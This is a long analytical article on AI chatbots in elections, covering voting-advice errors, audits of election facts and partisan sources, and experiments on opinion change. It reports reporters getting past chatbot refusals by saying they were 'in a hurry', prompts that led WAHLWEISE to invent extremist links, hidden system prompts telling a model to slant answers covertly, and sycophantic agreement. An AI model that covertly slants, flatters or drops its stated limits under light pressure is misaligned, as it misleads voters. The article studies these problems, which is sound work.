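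In most mismatches, Gemini recommended a party on the same side of politics as the formula's choice. Nearly all the additional AfD recommendations went to people the formula had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the free-market FDP, and most people it had matched with Die Linke were recommended the centre-left SPD instead. As in the Netherlands, Gemini usually identified a voter's side correctly but was less reliable at choosing a party within it.

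Chance does not explain the pattern, because the parties' shares were practically identical when Atkinson and Saproza repeated the whole exercise. Individual advice was less stable, and 15 percent of voters were advised to vote for a different party the second time. A user who asked only once could not tell whether her advice would have changed.

The pair offer several possible causes. The AfD gets a lot of media attention, so its name may have appeared more often in the model's training data. Gemini may also rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, which would steer voters who want less immigration towards the AfD. In that case, Gemini and the experts disagree about where the CDU/CSU stands, and the experts could be wrong.

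Another possibility is that Gemini misinterpreted voters' views on taxes. The paper describes the survey's tax scale as running from lower taxes to more services, but the prompt described it as running the other way. Atkinson and Saproza say that they reversed this item for their analysis, so the data matched the prompt if they did so before uploading the files. Otherwise, Gemini read every voter's answer backwards, which alone could lead it to recommend the AfD instead of the BSW to people who want generous services and little immigration. The high agreement with the expert model makes this error less likely, but publishing the uploaded files would settle the question.

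### Left-leaning opinions and right-leaning advice

The AfD result is surprising because models mostly lean left in questionnaire studies. Dormuth and colleagues found the usual lean in early 2025 when they asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and a smaller version of DeepSeek R1 for their own views on the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements, repeating each statement five times. By the Wahl-O-Mat's formula, the models agreed most with the Greens (79 percent on average), followed by the SPD and Die Linke (76 to 77 percent). They agreed less with the CDU (47 percent) and least with the AfD (28 percent).

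Gemini steered extra voters towards the AfD, the opposite of what these scores would lead one to expect. The studies used different models, so the contrast is only suggestive, but the tasks also differ. To advise a voter, a model must identify each party's positions and weigh her answers against them, neither of which is needed to state a view on a minimum wage of 15 euros. A mistake in either step can favour a party whose policies the model would reject if asked.

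### Tools built for elections

Some developers have tried to correct the first kind of mistake by giving the model the parties' own documents. Wahl.Chat, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and WAHLWEISE, which runs on Meta's Llama, search party manifestos for relevant passages, and the model writes its answer from them. Both are advertised as neutral. Michel Schimpf, who launched Wahl.Chat with a team of researchers, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that the chatbot would say so if a manifesto did not cover a point.

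Shortly before the 2025 election, Dormuth and colleagues asked Wahl.Chat where five parties stood on each of the Wahl-O-Mat's 38 statements, and compared its answers with the parties' own. The answers differed in 25 percent of cases and were the reverse of the party's position in 5.5 percent.

The FDP had agreed with a statement that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels. Wahl.Chat inferred that the party might be opposed, based on passages in which it favoured climate-friendly heating and openness to different technologies. When the researchers reworded the question, the chatbot began its answer with a plain "No". On facial recognition at railway stations, it described the AfD as opposed under one wording and in favour under the other.

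The 25 percent figure makes the tool look worse than it is. Most of the differences were between a neutral answer and a definite one, and one of the two question forms gave Wahl.Chat no neutral option. A manifesto may also be vague on a point that the party clarified for the Wahl-O-Mat. The outright reversals are harder to excuse. They were most common for the FDP and the CDU, at 7.9 percent, but that is about six answers for each party, too few to tell whether the errors favour a side.

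WAHLWEISE, whose website had promised users that they could "vote with confidence", did worse. Its answers differed from the parties' stated positions in more than half of cases. Simple manipulative prompts also led it to invent links between parties and right-wing extremists.

Atkinson and Saproza cite GermanPartiesQA, a 2025 benchmark by Batzner and colleagues, as evidence that off-the-shelf chatbots also struggle to place German parties when judged against the parties' own Wahl-O-Mat answers. Gemini was tested on three broad issues, which are probably easier than 38 specific ones, so its 68 percent agreement with the expert model may be close to the best it can do.

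### The benefit for poorly informed voters

The argument for letting chatbots give voting advice is that voting advice applications mostly reach the people who need them least, since their typical users are young, educated and already interested in politics. Millions of other people have a chatbot on their phones and can ask it what a term means. Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a Wahl-O-Mat user who doesn't understand 10 of the statements clicks at random, and those clicks count towards the result.

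Before the European election of June 2024, Zhu and colleagues had 331 people in Germany try a chatbot built on GPT-4o. It answered their questions, then presented policy statements one at a time and explained how their response to each compared with the parties' platforms. The median session lasted about ten minutes. Participants with less education were more likely to feel informed afterwards.

Feeling informed is weak evidence of benefit, since a confident wrong answer can also make people feel informed. The participants were also very unlike the people whom ordinary voting advice tools fail to reach. They leaned left, and 88 percent had already used the Wahl-O-Mat, compared with an estimated 37 percent of eligible voters.

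Atkinson and Saproza have better evidence on this point because they measured how closely parties matched voters' stated views. The expected gain from following Gemini's advice was 43 percent higher for voters with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32 percent higher for those with the least education than for those with the most. These voters gained more because the parties they had chosen themselves were further from their stated views. The advice itself was no better for them, since how far it fell short of the best match did not vary significantly with interest or education.

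Those voters are also less likely to notice a mistake. Someone who follows politics closely would be puzzled if a chatbot told her to vote for the AfD when her answers fit the CDU, but someone who does not would have little reason to doubt the advice and could not easily find out what went wrong. A Wahl-O-Mat user can go back through the statements and see which ones put a party on top. A chatbot can also give reasons, but Atkinson and Saproza point out that nobody can be certain why a model recommended a particular party. The user could check the reasons against the manifestos, but that would involve most of the work she had hoped to avoid.

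Whether a voter is better off with the chatbot depends on what she would have done otherwise. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, made this point to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), adding that few voters would spend hours researching candidates at a government office. Going by the German figures, a voter who would otherwise have given the choice little thought would more often gain than lose by following Gemini, at least on the three issues. A voter who would otherwise have used the Wahl-O-Mat would probably lose, since Gemini missed the best match for about a third of people. Velez prefers a chatbot that draws on a curated and verified database of policy positions.

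Even advice that helps most of the people who take it can distort an election, because errors in the same direction add up. If one German voter in twenty followed Gemini instead of the expert model, the AfD's share of the vote would rise by about half a percentage point, assuming the survey sample is representative. An error of this size would seldom change who governs, but it could cost a small party near Germany's 5 percent threshold its seats. Perhaps few people take such advice now. In a 2025 Dutch survey, 17 percent of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for voting advice, compared with 6 percent of those aged 55 and over (University of Amsterdam, 2025).

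Zhu recommends asking a chatbot about the parties rather than asking which one to vote for. The errors in Wahl.Chat show that answers about the parties can also be wrong, but a claim about one party's position on heating is much easier to check than a claim that the party suits the voter best.

### Refusals that give way

Developers could avoid giving bad voting advice by having their chatbots decline to give any. The Dutch authority has asked them to do this, and van der Burgt compares it to chatbots' refusal to help with improvised weapons. The authority also argues that AI systems that give voting advice should meet the European Union's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

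Before the 2024 American election, OpenAI said in a post that it had instructed ChatGPT to "not express political preferences or recommend candidates even when asked explicitly". Atkinson and Saproza, who quote the post, found that the models they tried would usually recommend a party anyway if pressed. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) does not repeat the commitment. It promises instead that ChatGPT will be "objective by default", and says the model should not hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge a user. It also describes a ban on political advertising and mass campaign messaging, and a partnership that supplies official information on registration and polling places.

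Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, reporters from the public broadcaster NPR asked Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini about five New York races, including those for governor and attorney general, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). The reporters posed as three voters: a liberal in Brooklyn concerned about abortion rights, an independent in Brooklyn concerned about the cost of living, and a conservative in western New York who opposed gun regulations.

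All five chatbots declined at first. The reporters got around most of the refusals by saying the user was "in a hurry". Within two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini had given both the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates to consider. None gave the independent a list. Grok went from "I can't and won't tell you whom to vote for" to "Here's a simple, quick list". Tim Chambers of the consultancy Dewey Square Group, who reviewed the transcripts, said his research team calls such answers "leaky refusals".

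OpenAI replied that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. The reporters did push, but voters might ordinarily say they are in a hurry just before an election, and saying so is hardly a sophisticated way around a safeguard. Anthropic said that Claude's two lists reflected criteria in the prompts and that it had recently updated Claude's default instructions to improve such answers. It also said that requests for advice on how to vote appeared in about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September. Meta gave a general statement about its spending on safety, and SpaceX, which now runs Grok, did not respond.

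Anthropic's first point is somewhat persuasive. If a user says that abortion rights matter most to her, a list of candidates who support them is close to what a voting advice application would produce, and in a two-party race it is unlikely to be badly wrong. The Dutch and German errors occurred mostly when chatbots had to choose between parties with similar positions, and a New York voter with one clear priority seldom faces that choice.

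The test found no sign of bias between left and right, since the same four chatbots helped both partisans. The independent got the least help, although she had the least idea of whom to choose. There may be a good reason for that, because candidates of both parties promise to lower the cost of living, and a chatbot that named some of them would have had to judge whose plan was better. With only one independent persona and a handful of prompts, the test cannot show whether the chatbots were reacting to her politics or to her choice of issue.

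A chatbot that refuses to give voting advice but relents when asked again may be worse for users than one that always refuses or one that openly gives advice. If a chatbot always refused, voters would know to look elsewhere. If it openly gave advice, its developer would have a reason to publish a method and test the results, as the makers of voting advice applications do. When a chatbot refuses only at first, whether voters get advice depends on whether they ask again, and a list that follows a statement of neutrality may seem more impartial than it is.

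## Audits of the facts, sources and parties that chatbots present

Voters who would never ask a chatbot which party to choose may still ask it when registration closes, who is running in their district or what the candidates said this week. Researchers audit such answers by sending chatbots many ordinary questions and checking the replies. Besides slant, they find errors, such as a wrong registration deadline, and poor sources. For example, a chatbot may take its summary of a tax plan from the candidate's supporters without telling the user, though the summary may still be correct.

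In 2024, ChatGPT and Copilot refused some of the election questions that Damião and colleagues sent them. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that by September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were starting to answer more election questions.

### Wrong dates and missing steps

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Digital audited seven products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG): ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked them about every candidate in 63 close races. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026).

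In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact. In 5.9 percent, the mistake could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Bot Mutiny reports that one of Claude's answers gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

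Anthropic objected that IFPG had collected some of Claude's answers through an API, a connection meant for programmers, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and website answers internally and found them comparable. The objection is reasonable because a system prompt can change a model's answers substantially, and outsiders cannot easily judge an internal comparison. Two other audits from 2026 help show how much the objection matters.

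In June, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 15 questions about voting in each of ten states and checked the answers against official sources. Their study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, found that 12 percent of the English answers were outdated or wrong and another 16 percent left out something a voter might need. The other audit, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, covers 3,136 prompts about news, politics and consumer questions.

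| Chatbot | Forum AI: answers with a factual error | De la Fuente and colleagues: answers incomplete, outdated or wrong | IFPG: voting answers wrong or outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% | 11% | 10% |
| Gemini | 25% | 16% | not given |
| Claude | 41% | 36% | 33% |
| Grok | 43% | 34% | not tested |

The columns measure different things, but Claude did much worse than ChatGPT in all of them. De la Fuente and colleagues also tested both through APIs, so API access could explain the gap only if it worsened Claude's results far more than ChatGPT's. They tested Meta's Muse Spark by hand in the ordinary chatbot, and it did slightly worse than Claude.

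Many of the errors came from rules that had recently changed. In Arizona, a voter whose signature officials cannot verify has five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the problem. Five of the six models gave the old limit of five business days. After a Tuesday election, a voter who relied on that answer could be two days late.

Citing more government sites did not necessarily make a model more accurate. The two most accurate models were GPT-5.5, where such sites made up 95 percent of citations, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, where they made up 38 percent. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete.

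These audits found that the chatbots served Spanish speakers worse. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 71 percent of English answers accurate and complete, but only 55 percent of Spanish ones. In the IFPG audit, 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. This is a quality-of-service harm. The audits did not test whether the errors fell more heavily on one side's voters, but worse service in Spanish would put a party at a disadvantage wherever Spanish speakers favoured it more than other voters did.

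### Errors, sources and slant in answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Of more than 3,000 answers, 45 percent had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or misleading attribution, affected 31 percent of answers, major inaccuracies affected 20 percent, and some answers had both.

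Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, according to The Sofia Globe's *Study*. The figure is therefore not the share of answers that were false.

ASIS International reports that the journalists also judged whether the assistants distinguished opinion from fact and gave enough context. Failing at either can slant an answer. For example, a chatbot that presents a columnist's opinion as fact may favour the columnist's side. But the journalists scored each answer separately, so the 45 percent does not measure political bias.

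The study followed one that the BBC published in February 2025. The EBU saw improvement since then, though it could not compare the two sets of results directly. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU has looked for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, when it called for stricter accountability for AI companies. Those figures describe the assistants of 2025, and broadcasters who compete with AI for audiences have an interest in the result.

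Forum AI scored errors, neutrality and sources separately, using model judges that agreed with a panel of experts from both American parties 86 percent of the time. In May 2026, it reported that 90 percent of answers about the midterms failed on at least one of the three. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of election answers contained a factual error. More than half of all election answers therefore failed on neutrality or sources without containing a factual error, and reading the 90 percent as an error rate would greatly overstate how often the chatbots got facts wrong. Claude had the best sources of the four chatbots, but 41 percent of its answers contained errors.

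Almost a quarter of answers across all topics failed the neutrality check. ChatGPT's failures leaned left 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's 5 times, while Grok's leaned right 4 times as often as left. These ratios don't show how often each chatbot failed.

Forum AI counts several behaviours as failures of neutrality, and these need to be separated because they would affect voters differently. ChatGPT and Grok both failed on a pair of prompts, one stating that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with each prompt, which is sycophancy and favoured neither side. Grok took the right-wing position both times, which would be political bias if it did so regularly. Claude and Gemini passed.

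Conservative critics in the United States often complain about what chatbots leave out. Fox News reported that three major chatbots, when asked for the latest major developments involving the Democratic politician Graham Platner, largely ignored a controversy over his old Reddit posts. Asking the same question about Republicans with comparable controversies would help show whether the omission reflects political bias or just a focus on recent news.

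### Partisan sites that pass as local news

Political groups in the United States run websites that look like local newspapers, which journalists call "pink slime". Both progressives and conservatives fund them, and most carry no local reporting, according to *Pink Slime*, a report from Columbia University's Tow Center. In Alaska's 2026 Senate race, for example, American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent, and the Republican-aligned One Nation was behind The Alaska Navigator. Readers could not tell from either site's name which side it was on.

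In September 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of how often chatbots cite partisan news sites. Its analysts asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and collected 168 answers, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). The chatbots cited at least one partisan site in 48.2 percent of answers. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7 percent of answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in the answer itself.

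ChatGPT cited partisan sites most often (in 70.8 percent of answers) and Grok least often (29.2 percent). Each chatbot gave 24 answers, so the gap between ChatGPT and the next two, Copilot and Perplexity (54.2 percent each), is only four answers and could easily be due to chance.

NewsGuard's questions involved sites it had picked in advance, so these percentages do not measure how likely an ordinary election question is to bring up a partisan site. De la Fuente and colleagues found no tendency to cite partisan sources in answers about voting procedures. About 60 percent of citations went to government sites and another 25 percent to civic nonprofits.

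In the IFPG audit, partisan outlets made up 8.3 percent of citations when questions repeated attacks on candidates, while the share from reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18 to 4 percent. The average answer had about ten citations, so 8.3 percent could mean that most answers to such questions cited one partisan outlet or that a few answers cited many. The researchers tested only attacks on Democrats, so the results cannot show whether chatbots would cite different sources when questions repeat attacks on Republicans.

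In NewsGuard's audit, left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. Publishing volume could explain some or all of this gap, since NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often in the period. If left-leaning sites had published 300 articles about a set of races and right-leaning sites 100, a search tool that ignored politics would return about three left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one. To show that a model or its search tool favored one side, a researcher would have to compare each side's citations per relevant article published.

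The number of sites would be a poor baseline. The Tow Center found that the vast majority of pink-slime sites belonged to one network, Metric Media, which had more than 1,100 sites and ties to conservative and pro-business groups. Based on the number of sites, one would expect the right to lead.

If more left-leaning sources were available for the chatbots to cite, that could explain the imbalance without a left-leaning bias in the models, but users would still see the same lopsided set of sources. NewsGuard also counted citations and did not assess what the chatbots wrote. A chatbot could cite a partisan site for the date of a debate without repeating the site's opinions.

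NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem. It sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and in June 2026 it launched a chatbot that draws only on publishers it has vetted (NewsGuard, 2026). This interest is a good reason for someone else to repeat the audit, but it does not make the counts wrong.

Reliable sources can also lean to one side. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found that nearly 99 percent of the sources chatbots cited were generally credible by NewsGuard's ratings, but that the mix leaned left. The lean remained when the researchers excluded the fact-checker PolitiFact, the most frequent source, and filtering out every unreliable site would have barely changed it. The study did not determine whether the cause was the models, their search tools or the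 material available online.

### Pages written for chatbots to repeat

Campaigns and influence operations now write material in the hope that chatbots will repeat it, a practice known as generative engine optimization. A page on a national issue competes with thousands of others, but there may be very few pages about a race for a single seat in Congress, so a small number of new ones can supply much of a chatbot's answer about that race.

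In the IFPG audit, local and regional news made up 17 percent of all the chatbots' citations, national news 10.8 percent and campaign websites only 4.6 percent. Praise for a candidate may therefore have a better chance of reaching voters through chatbots if it appears on a site that imitates a local newspaper than if it appears on a campaign website.

Less than two weeks before the midterms, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability (Huo, 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, said he had the most detailed published plan, and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. Its source code, which search tools read but most visitors never see, labelled them "news articles".

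The Beacon is one of ten such sites, each promoting one Democrat in a close House race. They belong to a larger group of 37 sites that mostly support Democrats. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of NPR's test answers, about half, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). NPR could not find out who runs the sites, and the campaign arm of the House Democrats denied involvement. Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so a developer can evidently address the problem.

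McCann may have had the most detailed plan. If so, the answer contained no error, but its source was poor and its selection was slanted, because somebody had built a site to publicise his plans and perhaps nobody had done so for his opponent. This slant could occur even if ChatGPT did not favour Democrats. An equally large network for Republicans might have had the same success, but NPR's test does not show whether it would.

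Other methods are less deceptive. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that campaign strategists publish more material in formats they believe chatbots prefer, such as bullet points, and that candidates who speak often in the local press and on social media probably benefit too. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence at Georgetown University, told Huo that it makes sense for campaigns to adapt their message for chatbots but that posing as a news outlet is deception. She added that opposition researchers work to make damaging information about candidates easy to find.

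Such information can reach a voter in a properly attributed answer. When a reporter from NOTUS asked ChatGPT about the record on crime of Roy Cooper, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in North Carolina, the chatbot wrote that critics call him soft on crime and listed their reasons. A voter can see from the attribution that these are criticisms, but she can't tell whether the list is fair or whether an answer about his opponent would have included a similar one.

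Chatbots are much better at resisting false claims. De la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions that contained false or misleading claims about elections, and the models refuted the claims in 91 percent of English answers and affirmed them in about 1 percent. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots also did better than expected with false stories pushed by China, Iran and Russia. But journalists and officials have often already debunked well-known falsehoods, so a chatbot can find their corrections. Fact-checkers have nothing to correct on a page of true, flattering statements about a candidate, so the ability to refute false claims offers little protection against that kind of page.

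### Which parties and issues get mentioned

The counts of party mentions described earlier come from an audit of chatbots and search engines that Damião and colleagues published in March 2026. In the week before the European Parliament election of June 2024 and again before the American presidential election that November, they had automated browsers type neutral questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from five European countries and 15 American counties. Each query started in a fresh browser so that earlier searches could not affect the results. They also questioned ChatGPT and Copilot. They counted names in the headlines and web addresses of search results and in the full text of chatbot answers, and compared the counts with polls, past election results and media coverage.

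The data covered about 4,360 first pages of search results. In Europe, the radical right's share of mentions on Google was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls, 32 above its previous election result and 17 above its share of media coverage. On DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, the radical right got more mentions than all other political families combined. Most results led to general pages about the election and named no party, so the skew applies only to the minority that named one.

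In the United States, both parties got similar numbers of mentions. On Google, 83 percent of the results about issues covered topics that matter more to Republican voters. Much of that share came from the economy, which many voters on both sides care about, but it was still 62 percent with the economy excluded. The other three engines were fairly balanced.

Overall, the chatbots were more balanced than the search engines. The main exceptions in Europe were that ChatGPT frequently mentioned the radical right and both chatbots gave the Greens more attention than most baselines would suggest. On American issues, ChatGPT mentioned topics that matter mostly to Republicans almost twice as often as topics that matter mostly to Democrats, but its overall mix of issues was close to what voters as a whole considered important.

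All the chatbot findings rest on 205 answers, 128 for Europe and 77 for the United States. If the European answers were spread evenly over two chatbots and five countries, there would be about 13 for each combination. If half of those 13 mention a party, the margin of error is roughly 27 percentage points. Even with 64 answers for each chatbot, it is about 12 points, and refusals further reduce the number of usable answers. The sample can support rough claims about direction, such as that ChatGPT in June 2024 did not mention parties in proportion to their support, but it is too small to compare countries or rank the two chatbots. For comparison, an MIT study reported by Fortune (2025) covered 16 million AI answers about elections.

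Damião and colleagues conclude that media coverage cannot fully explain the radical right's prominence in search engines and ChatGPT. Their results support this for the search engines but not for ChatGPT, where the radical right's share of mentions did not exceed its share of coverage.

The ChatGPT model tested, GPT-4o, answered without searching the web. Many chatbots now search before they answer, so the larger and more skewed set of search results may be a better guide to their current behaviour than the 205 answers.

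## Laboratory experiments on whether slanted answers change opinions

A voter can read a slanted answer and keep exactly the opinion she had before. To find out whether such answers change minds, researchers ask people for their views, have them talk to a chatbot and then ask again. Discussions of the results often run together three conditions that differ in what the researchers told the model to do:

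- With a default slant, the researchers give the model a topic but no side to take, so any slant comes from its training.
- With an instructed slant, they secretly tell the model to favour one side, while the user thinks she is getting ordinary information or advice.
- In open persuasion, they tell the model to change the user's mind, and it argues for one side without posing as a neutral source.

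Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about a ballot measure gets the model's default slant. If the company or campaign that runs the chatbot had put partisan instructions in its system prompt, she would get an instructed slant instead.

### Hidden instructions to take a side

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiment on models instructed to give slanted answers, reported in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats online and randomly gave each a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, without telling them that the versions differed.

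A hidden instruction before each message created the slant. The liberal version's instruction was to respond as "a radical left US Democrat", take a specified position on the topic and avoid words such as "liberal" that would reveal the slant. The neutral version's instruction was to respond as a neutral citizen with no feelings either way.

In one task, participants used a chatbot to learn about two obscure topics. One was a policy conservatives tend to support, either covenant marriage (a marriage licence that makes divorce harder) or a unilateral foreign policy. The other was one liberals tend to support, either the Lacey Act of 1900 (which bans trafficking in wildlife and plants) or zoning for apartment buildings. For each topic, participants rated their agreement with a statement, sent the chatbot between 3 and 20 messages, and then rated their agreement again. About 81 percent began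 by asking what the topic was and only about 6 percent asked for the model's opinion, so they used the chatbot much as people do when looking something up.

The researchers analysed the change in each person's answer with this equation, separately for Democrats and Republicans:

change = β₀ + β₁ × L + β₂ × C + ε

L is 1 for people who talked to the liberal version and 0 for everyone else, and C is defined the same way for the conservative version. Both are 0 for people who talked to the neutral version, so β₁ and β₂ measure how far each slanted version moved people compared with the neutral one. The last term, ε, covers everything else that affects a person's answer. Positive coefficients mean a move to the right and negative ones a move to the left. An asterisk marks differences that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time.

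| Topics | Participants | Liberal version (β₁) | Conservative version (β₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative-supported | Democrats | −0.85* | 0.98* |
| Conservative-supported | Republicans | −0.79* | 0.19 |
| Liberal-supported | Democrats | 0.01 | 1.44* |
| Liberal-supported | Republicans | 0.20 | 1.42* |

The coefficients come from an ordinal logistic regression, so they describe changes in odds. Suppose 30 percent of Democrats would move to the right after talking to the neutral version, which is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. A coefficient of 0.98 multiplies those odds by about 2.7, to 1.14, so 53 percent would move to the right after talking to the conservative version. That is a large effect for conversations that averaged five messages, but the estimates are rough because each group had only about 50 people.

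In one conversation, a Republican told the conservative version of the model that apartment zoning seemed a good way to help people who cannot afford to buy. The model agreed that it could help renters, then added that "some argue" it brings overcrowding, traffic and lower property values. The participant replied that they hadn't thought of these points, and went from agreeing with the policy to strongly disagreeing. Nothing in the model's reply was plainly false, but it gave the objections far more room than the benefits.

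### Null results and a neutral version that moved people

Three of the eight coefficients are close to zero. Republicans who talked to the conservative version about conservative topics probably changed little because many already agreed with it. The liberal version also failed to move anyone on liberal topics. The neutral version had already moved both Democrats and Republicans towards supporting the Lacey Act and apartment zoning, so the liberal version had little left to add.

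Fisher and colleagues suggest that people have no party line to follow on such obscure issues. A conservative who learns that the Lacey Act carries criminal penalties may like it for that reason. It is also possible that the neutral version leaned left, in which case the table understates the effect of the liberal version and overstates that of the conservative one, because both coefficients use the neutral version as their baseline. The experiment can't show whether it did, because it had no group that learned about the topics without a chatbot.

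The answer scale probably increased the measured shift in opinion in every group. Before the conversation, participants could say they didn't know enough to answer, which counted as 0, but afterwards they had to pick a side. Anyone who started at 0 had to move. This applied equally to all three versions, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

The results were similar among people who had known nothing about their topic, with one exception. The liberal version's effect on Republicans was about the same size as before but no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the group was smaller.

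### Dividing a city budget

In the other task, each participant played a mayor dividing spare money between four services. Participants proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and then submitted a final one. Their splits shifted most when the model's slant opposed their party. The table gives average changes in percentage points of the budget.

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
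|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative version | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal version | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Across both parties and both slants, 12 of the 16 comparisons with the neutral version were statistically significant. The liberal version's effect on Republicans' funding for veterans was the weakest.

This task is weaker evidence about people who only want information. The hidden instruction specified which services should get more money, and the model's comments on each proposal included that recommendation. Almost half of participants asked the model for its opinion. Some may also have revised their budgets because revising seemed to be the purpose of the exercise, although they were instructed to make the final split represent their own view.

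The conversations help explain how the slant worked. Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the rhetorical techniques in each one, such as appeals to authority, and found no significant difference between the three versions. The versions differed in which aspects of the budget they stressed, with the conservative one focusing on safety and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one on fairness and the needs of vulnerable residents. A user would have had trouble spotting this slant by looking for manipulative language.

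GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and no mainstream chatbot has instructions to answer as a radical partisan. The experiment is good evidence that a strong, hidden slant can shift people's opinions, even against their party's usual position. But it doesn't measure the effect of the milder slant that chatbots have by default.

### Models that nobody told to take a side

Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, tested the effect of models' default slant on voters during the American presidential campaign, when Joe Biden was still the expected Democratic candidate. They had 695 registered voters discuss Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone. Another 240 voters wrote down their thoughts on political questions instead.

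Participants divided 100 percent between Biden and Trump before and after either talking to a chatbot or only writing. Among those who talked to a chatbot, Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4 percent. It rose from 8.1 to 10.6 percent among Trump supporters and from 50 to 54.2 percent among undecided voters, and stayed at 93.1 percent among Biden supporters. Compared with the writing-only group, the three models raised Biden's share by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

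The paper's best-known figure is a larger change, the growth in Biden's lead over Trump among participants from 0.7 to 4.6 percent. To calculate the lead, the researchers counted anyone who gave Biden more than half as a Biden voter, so a slight preference counted as much as full support. If 10 voters in 100 moved from 50 to 55 percent for Biden, his average share would rise by only half a point, but his lead would rise by 10. The change in the average better shows how much the conversations moved people.

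It is also unclear whether the models' slant caused the shift. All three models favoured Biden in these conversations, Llama the most and GPT-4 the least. Undecided voters responded as one would expect if slant were the cause, moving 7 points towards Biden after talking to Llama and not significantly after talking to GPT-4. Trump supporters showed the opposite pattern, moving 3.3 points with GPT-4 and only 0.8 with Llama, and some said that the obvious slant had put them off. To isolate the effect of slant, the study would have needed a group that talked to a balanced chatbot. Even a balanced conversation might have moved some Trump supporters, if they heard arguments for Biden that were new to them. Potter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which features of the conversations mattered.

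*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) directly compared models' default slant with slant they were instructed to adopt. The paper's current version describes an experiment with 1,523 Americans and newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Grok 4.3. Each participant considered four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For each proposal, participants either talked with a model for three minutes or had no conversation, then said whether they supported it.

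The researchers had measured where the models stood on each topic and used the most liberal and most conservative ones. Some participants talked to a model whose only instruction was to stay on topic. Others talked to the same model with a system prompt to argue its side.

The models had no detectable effect on opinions when they were not instructed to argue for their position. The estimated shift towards the model's position was −0.2 percentage points. Instructing the models to argue for their position increased the shift by 10.6 points. Pooling the two conditions gave an average shift of 3.5 points, which is misleading on its own because nearly all of it came from the models with instructions.

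When left to behave naturally, neither the liberal nor the conservative models moved people to the left compared with those who had no conversation or talked to a model told to present both sides. If even the most conservative of these models lean left, their shared slant should have caused such a shift, though comparing the models only with each other would miss it.

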